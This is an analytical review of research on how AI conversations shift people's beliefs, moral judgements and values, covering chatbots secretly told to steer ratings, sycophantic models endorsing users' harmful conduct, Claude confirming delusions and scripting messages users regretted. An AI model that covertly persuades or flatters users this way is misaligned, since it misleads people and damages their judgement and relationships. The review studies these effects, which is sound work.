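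Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. But the advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and no effect when ChatGPT recommended taking a small reward immediately.

### Beliefs that evidence can change

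The most durable effect of talking to an AI system is on beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

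In the first study, confidence in the theory fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (d = 1.15). The researchers found no significant rebound after ten days or two months. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In a second study, the immediate drop was 12.3 points.

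Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Those ratings could have dropped just from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer to give a less extreme one next time. But the researchers selected the control group the same way, and its belief fell by only about 1%, compared with 21% in the treatment group.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested why conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect changed little when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the dialogue with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.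 In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report that the effect also occurs when people think the AI is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that such chatbots work even though people know they are AI.

Arguments mattered a great deal for conspiracy theories and hardly at all for the trolley problem, perhaps partly because the trolley arguments were shallow. A conspiracy theory is also a claim about what happened, so evidence can count against it, whereas no fact settles whether to push the stranger. A woman who stops believing that her government staged a terrorist attack may value security and honesty as much as before. The two-month result is therefore good evidence that a conversation can change a belief for months, but weak evidence that it can change a value for that long.

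The first study also measured whether the change spread to topics the conversation had not covered, which most experiments on moral views do not measure. In the treatment group, belief in the discussed conspiracy theory fell by 21%, while belief in 15 others fell by about 8%.

### A chatbot that steered ratings towards the middle

Teng and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's moral judgements, and whether any change lasts. They showed 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each scene was, from 1 to 9, and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenes, the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the rating by discussing the scene, and for the other four it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and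 dogs. Participants rated each scene again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenes a third time about two weeks later.

The chatbot was instructed to make participants more lenient about scenes they had rated above 5 and stricter about scenes they had rated below 5. It could push a rating of exactly 5 in either direction. Among the 47 participants who returned, the higher ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The lower ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. In the neutral condition, the average stayed near 5.5.

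The chatbot was therefore always steering people towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move their ratings that way. Suppose a student would usually rate the manager 6, but gives him 8 because her own boss has just passed her over. The chatbot tries to lower the rating. Two weeks later her irritation has gone and she gives her usual 6, as she would have done without the chatbot, but the study counts the drop as lasting persuasion.

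The flat average in the neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings, which tend to drift down, with low ones, which tend to drift up, and these changes cancel out. The study needs a comparison with neutral-condition ratings that started equally high or low.

Teng and colleagues check for regression to the mean in a supplement by splitting the neutral ratings into those above 5 and those below 5. Neither group changed reliably during the session, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. So the immediate effect holds up, although only just for leniency (p = 0.045). But people probably remembered the number they had given five minutes before, which would limit regression in either condition.

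The ratings had more room to change after two weeks, and the high neutral ratings did fall (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued against them. They fell by more than the targeted ratings did over the same period. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, because the targeted ratings stayed down, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions was closing. The targeted ratings fell by 0.50 during the session and another 0.17 afterwards, or 0.67 in all. If the high neutral ratings fell by, say, 0.50 over the two weeks, only 0.17 of the total would be due to the chatbot. To settle this, the researchers would have to compare the total change from first rating to last in both conditions, and they do not report that comparison.

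The evidence for increased strictness is weaker, even though the change was larger. Only 26 of the 47 people had rated any of their four discussed scenes below 5. Those ratings were unusually low, averaging 3.19 compared with 5.40 for the same people's ratings in the neutral condition, so they were likely to rise anyway. In the supplement, the low neutral ratings did drift upwards over the two weeks, and the comparison between conditions was too small to be informative.

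The effect sizes in the paper are also wrong, or at least they are not Cohen's d as normally defined. The abstract gives the largest as 2.069 and the main text gives it as 2.269, and either would be extremely large. The second figure looks like the standard deviation of people's changes, and the average change should have been divided by it. The average rise over the two weeks was 1.48 points, and 1.48 ÷ 2.269 is about 0.65. With 26 people, an effect of 0.65 fits the reported p-value of 0.008, while an effect of 2.27 would give a far smaller p-value.

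The other figures for these ratings fit the same explanation. Recalculated in this way, the effects are between 0.5 and 0.8 straight after the conversation and between 0.5 and 0.65 two weeks later. These results give little support to the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over time, although the variation in how much people changed did grow.

A rating of one manager's conduct measures an attitude, although the paper's title refers to "human moral values". If the conversations had changed something deeper, people should also have changed how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Their punishment ratings never changed reliably when the chatbot argued for leniency, and rose reliably only at the follow-up when it argued for strictness. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they didn't notice the persuasion.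 But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, so asking participants whether they noticed would have been better.

### Two models with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of regression by choosing at random which way to steer each person. They set up two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from *deontological* principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other reasoned from *utilitarian* principles, which hold that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome.

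They measured people's moral inclinations with *process dissociation*, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. A person may accept a harmful act because she cares about the outcome or because she doesn't mind harm very much, and the method uses two kinds of dilemma to separate these reasons. In ten *incongruent* dilemmas, the harm produces a greater good, so moral rules count against it but the outcome counts in its favor. An example might be torturing a man to find a bomb that will kill hundreds of people. In ten *congruent* dilemmas, a similar harm achieves much less, as it would if the bomb contained only paint, so both the rules and the outcome count against it.

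Let U be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and D the probability that she rejects the harm on principle when outcomes don't decide the matter for her. She rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma if either process leads her to, but in an incongruent one only if outcomes don't decide and principle does:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose one woman rejects the harm in all ten congruent dilemmas and in five of the ten incongruent ones. Her U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. A second woman rejects it in five of each. Her U is 0 and her D is 0.5. Anyone who looked only at the incongruent dilemmas would think the two women were alike, but the second accepts harm half the time whether it does any good or not. (If U is 1,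 the formula for D divides by zero, which is why Lyu and colleagues had to drop a participant whose answers all followed outcomes.)

In the first study, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. Before the conversations, the two groups had nearly identical scores. Straight after them, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored higher on deontological inclination than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the outcome-based model scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

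Lyu and colleagues describe this as only slight decay, but the first difference had shrunk by about 40% and the second by a quarter. Still, their study is better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study. It had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much people's answers would have changed just from judging the same dilemmas three times. But any such change should have been similar in both groups, as should regression to the mean, so neither easily explains why the groups still differed. A smaller worry is that 34 of the 160 people who began did not finish all three rounds, some perhaps because they disliked the model they had talked to.

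It is less clear what lasted. People answered the same 20 dilemmas in every round and discussed each one with the model, in nearly 50 exchanges per person. Two weeks later, someone could remember deciding that torture was justified in one dilemma, or the argument that had persuaded her, and repeat the verdict. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory and conclude that people had internalised the principles. Twenty new dilemmas in the last round would have tested this, because a person who had become more utilitarian would apply the principle to cases she had never discussed.

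### From dilemmas to policies

The second study came closer to such a test. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based model, the outcome-based model or no AI at all. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, those who talked to the rule-based model scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). Those who talked to the outcome-based model scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67). Each model therefore had an immediate effect of its own, but the study had no follow-up to test whether these effects lasted.

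Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including freedom of abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. According to Lyu and colleagues, the rule-based model lowered support for these policies by strengthening people's deontological inclination. They estimate that this reduced agreement by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for abortion, 0.44 for vaccination and 0.31 for torture. They found no such effect for the outcome-based model, and suggest that people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what those will be.

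These figures are *indirect effects*. Each is the amount the model raised people's deontological scores, multiplied by the strength of the association between those scores and opposition to the policy. Random assignment makes the first part trustworthy, but not the second. For instance, a religious upbringing could lead someone both to score high on deontology and to oppose abortion. Raising her score through a conversation might then not change her view of abortion. An indirect effect can also differ from zero when two groups have the same average support for the policy. The difference in support between people who had talked to the model and people who hadn't would be much stronger evidence.

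All 11 proposals were also for new policies. Lyu and colleagues argue that deontological thinking makes people wary of taking an active part in something that may be wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. That would explain why policies that appeal to opposite political camps lost support. But the results would look the same if the conversations had only made people more inclined to say no. Including proposals to keep existing policies would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

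### A thinking partner with instructions not to advise

Rahman and colleagues studied a conversation closer to an ordinary request for help, and measured values themselves. They had 200 American adults write advice for strangers in three dilemmas and fill in a third of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire after each. One was about the job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a young man who pays half his family's rent and looks after a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

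Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or promote any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text and could not reply to it. The researchers compiled this text from the same three models' summaries of the considerations already in the dilemma, and gave it the same label as the conversations.

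People who had a conversation with an AI shifted towards personal focus relative to those who read the fixed text, by 0.51 standard deviations with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini. The models did not differ reliably. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Concern for others fell in centred scores but hardly changed in raw ratings.

The other three groups of values did not all fall equally. In the published figures for ChatGPT, centred self-transcendence, which lies opposite self-enhancement on Schwartz's circle, fell by roughly 0.36 points and conservation fell by 0.2, while openness, which lies next to self-enhancement, rose by 0.2. This pattern fits the circle and is consistent with a real but brief turn towards self-interest.

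Most of the shift faded very quickly. Participants went straight on to the third dilemma, with no AI, and after about six minutes of reading, writing and rating, the differences from the fixed-text group were between −0.07 and +0.10 standard deviations. About a third of the narrowing came from the fixed-text group, whose scores rose a little. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

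The conversation also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text. People's values might have shifted as well if they had spent those minutes thinking alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the model's replies from that of extra thought. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the Western lean of commercial models caused the shift towards personal focus, but they did not test whether the replies in these conversations favoured ambition. People's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. How much people liked the model did not reliably predict how far their values shifted.

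### Why some shifts lasted and another did not

Two of the three preprints report effects after two weeks, and the third reports an effect that almost disappeared within minutes. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in so many ways.

| | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, first study | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up | 124 adults | 200 American adults |
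| What the AI was told to do | Steer each rating towards the middle of the scale, without saying so | Reason from rules, or from outcomes | Help people think, without advising or promoting values |
| Comparison | Neutral chat, same people | The opposite model | Fixed AI-written text |
| Measure | How immoral a scene is, from 1 to 9 | Deontological and utilitarian inclinations, from 20 dilemmas | Personal focus minus social focus, from value portraits |
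| Immediate effect | Lenient: down 0.50 points; strict: up 1.25 | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | d = 0.37 to 0.51 |
| Later effect | After two weeks: down 0.67 and up 1.48, partly through regression to the mean | After two weeks: d = 0.53 and 0.73 | One task later: d = −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Same items later | Yes | Yes | No |

One difference is *direction*. The models in the first two studies gave people arguments for a position, and people can remember arguments. In Bardi and Goodwin's account, this is how even a single discussion might have a lasting effect. The thinking partner had no position to argue for. It probably only brought some considerations to mind, as a cue does, and the next dilemma brought up others.

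The studies also differ in their test items. In the first two, people returned to scenes and dilemmas they had already discussed and judged, so they could repeat a verdict from memory. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits each time, which makes their test of persistence much harder to pass. In the conspiracy experiments, beliefs that people had not discussed changed well under half as much as the one they had, and moral verdicts may carry over to new cases just as weakly.

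Finally, a verdict on one scene is easier to change than an abstract priority. People usually have a baseline rating of achievement to return to, but few have a settled view of a teammate who passes the ball only to his friends. They may therefore have little to return to when they rate that scene, as with the moving light in the dark-room experiment.

Any of these differences could explain the results, and a fairly inexpensive experiment could separate them. Researchers could randomly assign people to a model that argues for a position or one that only helps them think. Two weeks later, they could ask half of each group about the same dilemmas and the other half about new ones, and give everyone a values questionnaire. If people's answers changed only on the dilemmas they had discussed, they would just be remembering their earlier verdicts. If their answers to new dilemmas and the questionnaire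 also changed, the evidence that AI changes people's values would be much stronger.

Even then, the experiment would show only the effect of one session. None of these studies followed people through months of ordinary use, so none could detect a change in the value hierarchy. Small daily shifts in priorities might add up, as Bardi and Goodwin's model allows, or people might get used to the assistant and stop being influenced by it. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use an assistant for months and others to do without one, then measure both groups' values with no assistant present.

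Such a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier answers. A difference of that size would be large compared with ordinary change, since adults in the long panels moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If an assistant caused a shift of 0.1 in a single year, people's views would be changing about fourteen times as fast as usual.

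## Influence in ordinary use, without any aim to persuade

Outside experiments, people mostly ask AI systems for help with a task, and nobody has instructed the system to change their minds. The woman with the job offer might ask the system to write a message to her partner, check a fact, or give an opinion on whether she was unfair to him last night. Any answer gives some considerations more weight than others, so it may influence her anyway. The direction of the influence depends partly on which values the answers express.

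### Whose values models express

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for those values in real conversations. For *Values in the Wild*, they sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a language model to discard those with mainly factual answers, which left 308,210. They then prompted a model to label every value in Claude's answers, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide them. For example, if a user complains that his job doesn't suit him, a suggestion to reshape the role might be labelled "personal agency", and a suggestion to use the job to learn new skills "professional growth".

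*Values in the Wild* found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These are mostly standards for doing a task well, so they are hardly values in Schwartz's sense. The rarer ones matter more here because they depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice. That is one view of what a relationship needs, and another adviser might have talked about loyalty or patience.

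Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. The last column of the table shows their figures recalculated for only the conversations in which users expressed a value.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share where the user expressed a value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
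| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |
| No value to respond to | 35.7% | |

Claude supported users' values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people asked for harmful or explicit material, so someone with an ordinary problem would rarely encounter it. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledged a concern but offered another way to see it, was more common in conversations about mental health and relationships.

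In 20.1% of the supportive conversations, Claude expressed the same value as the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate or flattery. Their method doesn't record who brought up a value first, so it can't show whether Claude adapted to the user or the user adapted to Claude. The labels also rely on Claude's judgement of its own conversations, 91% of which were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced.

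Political leanings are easier to compare with those of real people. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from real requests for writing help, producing about 2.5 million prompts. The models leaned the same way as one another on the vast majority of issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all of them were much closer to the views of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. Someone who switches assistants will therefore usually encounter the same lean. These results don't show whether users adopt that lean, which researchers have tested most directly with writing assistants.

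### Help with writing

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions in the posts, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards had shifted too.

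The change in the posts isn't surprising, since people accept suggestions to save time. The change in the survey answers has at least two possible explanations. The suggestions may have contained arguments the writers hadn't thought of, or the writers may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, which Bardi and Goodwin would call consistency maintenance.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied this again with about 2,500 people, in a paper published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one side. Their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect. The extra information in the suggestions didn't fully account for the shift, so writing with the assistant probably contributed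 too.

The researchers also warned people, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant might be biased, but neither warning reduced the effect. This poses a problem for Bardi and Goodwin's account, in which people can resist an influence once they know about it. But a writer who has received a general warning still doesn't know which of her sentences she would have written differently without help. By the time she has finished, the argument is in her own post and partly in her own words, so she has no obvious outside influence to resist.

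The co-writing result also fits the trolley and conspiracy experiments, in which knowing about the AI's role did little to reduce its influence. In the conspiracy experiments the arguments were mostly good, so people had less reason to resist them. The co-writing result is more worrying because the suggestions were one-sided by design. But the co-writing study tested only brief warnings, so it doesn't show that people would ignore a more specific one, such as a note beside each suggestion with the opposite argument.

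Both studies measured attitudes rather than values, and did so soon after the writing. Someone can change her mind about fracking without caring any more or less about nature or prosperity. The researchers also made the assistants more one-sided than ordinary ones, to see what a strong bias could do. To find out what happens without an added bias, researchers have to test an unmodified model.

### Looking up facts

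In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers asked GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher. For two others, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so any bias lay in their emphasis and wording.

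After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

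The ordinary summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The effect was small (d = 0.14), with the average reader of the ordinary AI summaries more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to "leaning towards a somewhat liberal stance", which overstates a change of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

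The finding is also less certain than it seems. When the researchers examined liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any group. That alone would be weak evidence, because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a test comparing the evidence for and against an effect moderately favoured no effect in each group. The effect of the liberal summaries is much more convincing because it appeared in all three groups.

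The comparison with Wikipedia also shows only that the two sources differ, not which of them is neutral. In their experiment on readers, Shu and colleagues used only two events, both of which divide left and right. GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, but the experiment did not include those.

AI summaries may have advantages that offset a slight slant. In two experiments reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on a factual test than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia. A student could therefore come away from a chatbot both better informed and slightly more favourable to strikes. The shift on strikes is a change in attitude that participants reported straight after reading, so it could have been gone by the next day.

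### Taking the user's side

A model can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with or flatter its user when an honest answer would be less welcome. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. When the strangers had agreed that the writer was at fault, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

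Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants talked to a model about a real conflict in their own lives. Some got a version that sided with them, and others got a version that didn't. Those who got the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

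Suppose the woman has quarrelled with her partner about the move and tells a chatbot that he is holding her back. The chatbot has heard only her account. If it agrees with her, she may not call him that evening. In the experiment, participants' intentions changed, along with their judgements about who was to blame. The woman could value her partner's happiness as much as before and simply believe that he is the one who should apologise.

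Like Lyu and colleagues' first study, this one compared two versions of a model. Part of the difference may therefore have arisen because the less agreeable version made people more willing to apologise than they would have been alone. The study also recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. But if someone does put off an apology, the relationship can suffer long after the chatbot's effect on them has worn off.

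People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. In a 2025 trial of 2,302 people by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters said they had followed its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group who had talked to the model about hobbies. The trial measured self-reported behaviour, not values, and people can follow advice because it suits values they already have.

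### Company

Companionship comes closest to the conditions under which Bardi and Goodwin would expect values to change, because people return to the same system day after day and some grow fond of it. Researchers have also run their longest trials on companionship. In a four-week trial reported in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

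People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers set only a daily minimum for use, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials with about 3,500 people, adjusting a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

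People usually want what they like, but these participants came to want more of something they enjoyed less, a change they might not approve of if they noticed it. Their preference for a kind of company changed, along with some of their beliefs about AI, since they also came to see the relationship-seeking versions more as friends than as tools. It would be a change in values if they now thought friendship itself less important, or loyalty to a machine as important as loyalty to people.

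Neither trial's main results include such a measure. Adding Schwartz's short questionnaire at the start and end of a four-week trial would take very little effort. A trial of 3,500 people would have a fair chance of detecting even a small effect.

### One and a half million conversations

Trials show what a system can do to volunteers, but researchers need records of ordinary use to learn how often ordinary conversations carry a risk. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their co-authors included outside academics.

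They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They use "values" in Schwartz's sense, to mean lasting principles. A chatbot might distort the beliefs of the woman with the job offer by convincing her that a failing firm is sound. It might distort her value judgement by leading her to dismiss her commitment to her partner as weakness, although loyalty matters a great deal to her. Or it might distort her actions by writing a cold message to her partner that she sends without much thought.

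A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. They compare this potential to a doctor's great power over what patients believe and do, which the doctor may use entirely for the patients' good.

| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Cases with signs that it had happened |
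|---|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Of value judgements | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Of actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Milder cases were more common. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, and 13,172 with such potential to distort actions. If those were all the cases, they made up about 0.5% and 0.9% of the sample. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

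In conversations about values, users almost always asked for a verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong" and "does he love me". Claude then called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told the user to leave, and few users objected. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' experiments, since Claude was judging someone it knew only from the user's account. In conversations about actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and some of them said "It wasn't me."

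The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The scheme also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad when rating value judgements. A woman who regularly asks whether her husband's behaviour is acceptable could count as a moderate case even if he is abusing her. The estimates also aren't compared with figures for human advisers, who readily judge other people's partners too.

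Potential was more common among users who were vulnerable, were attached to Claude, relied on it heavily or treated it as an authority, as one would expect if such people are easier to influence. But the same model rated both potential and these user characteristics from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both.

### How users rate these exchanges

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion, and for those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had gone wrong.

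The difference is partly a matter of definition, because regret was one of the signs that the researchers used to identify a distorted judgement or action, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, and so have no reason to complain. (The ratings also show that the feedback data did contain some signs of distorted value judgements, although the main sample had none.)

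The results suggest that most users didn't find these conversations unpleasant, so a company that relied on ratings alone would be unlikely to notice the problem. The results don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the rise, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude or to rate personal conversations.

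### What conversation logs can't show

Even perfect ratings of every transcript wouldn't show whether anyone's values had changed. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation by itself, so they couldn't follow a person over time. They had no data on users' values before they started using Claude, or on the values of similar people who don't use it. They could detect regret only if a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so they would miss the regret of someone who ended a relationship on Claude's advice and wished a year later that they hadn't.

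The absence of distorted value judgements in the main sample offers little reassurance, because they are hard to detect. A reader can spot a false belief in a transcript by comparing it with the facts, but to recognise a distorted value judgement, the reader would have to know what the person valued beforehand, and the person herself may not be sure. If people partly work out their priorities as they go, as the research on preferences suggests, she may have had no settled priorities for Claude to lead her away from.

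Researchers could study lasting change by inviting a random sample of users to fill in a values questionnaire every few months and, with their permission, linking their responses to their conversations with the AI. This would show whether people who often ask for moral verdicts change more than others, or change in the direction of the AI's answers. Only random assignment could show that the conversations caused the change.

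### Children and teenagers

The case for such research is strongest for the young, whose values are still forming. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, has fairly good data on their use of AI. It published new surveys of children and adults alongside *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), its research on AI companions. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day, which is about 28% of all children in that age group.

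Just over half of the children who used chatbots used them for schoolwork, and a similar share used them to answer questions or explore their interests. Only 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to, but 48% had used one either for that or for advice, so advice seems to be a much more common personal use than companionship. Among teenage users, 35% had used one for role play.

An earlier survey, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (May 2026), found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI, and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two surveys asked different questions, so growth in use may not account for the whole gap between 56% and 81%. The share of children who use AI for company was no higher in the later survey, at about 7% of all children.

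Estimates of how many young people have an "AI companion" vary widely with the definition. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom had interacted with one, while Ofcom found that only 12% of adult chatbot users had interacted with an AI character. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a 2025 survey by McStay and Vian Bakir, who screened 1,279 people aged 13 to 18 and found that 79% had used an AI companion. But the "companion" was usually ChatGPT, which 78% of these users named. Their main reason for using it was advice, and the least common was romance and sex, at about 5%.

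Just over half of the teenagers in McStay's survey had confided something serious or important to an AI system. Two-thirds said that AI had no effect on their friendships, but 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it, which deserves attention. The teenagers' reports of no effect are weak evidence that there was none, because people often fail to notice such influence, as many did in the first trolley experiment.

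Low trust may limit how much these systems influence young people. At Bennington, students trusted many of the teachers who influenced them. Autonomy found that only one in four young adults trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Teenagers are divided about AI as a source of news. In Ofcom's May survey, 40% of the 13- to 17-year-olds who used AI would trust an AI-written article at least as much as one by a person, and 43% would trust it less. But low trust doesn't fully protect people, since those in the co-writing experiments didn't resist even after a warning.

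These surveys measured use, trust and self-reported effects, not values, and the randomised trials described above studied adults. Applying the adult results directly to teenagers would be a mistake, because teenagers have had less time to form a baseline to return to. They may change more, and they will also change a good deal for other reasons, as the pupils in Bardi and colleagues' research did within nine months. Researchers who measured teenagers' values before and after they started using an assistant would find large changes, and could easily attribute to the assistant changes that come with growing up.

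Researchers therefore need a comparison group, which is becoming difficult to find. With 81% of children already using chatbots, the rest are likely to differ from them in many ways, including how strict their parents are. In June 2026, the British government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict similar features in other chatbots. Researchers could compare people just below and just above the age limit, who should otherwise be much alike, but if McStay's figures are right, this would reveal almost nothing about how chatbots' advice affects teenagers' values. By those figures, only about 5% of teenage users want romance or sex from these systems, so most would keep asking ChatGPT for advice as before.

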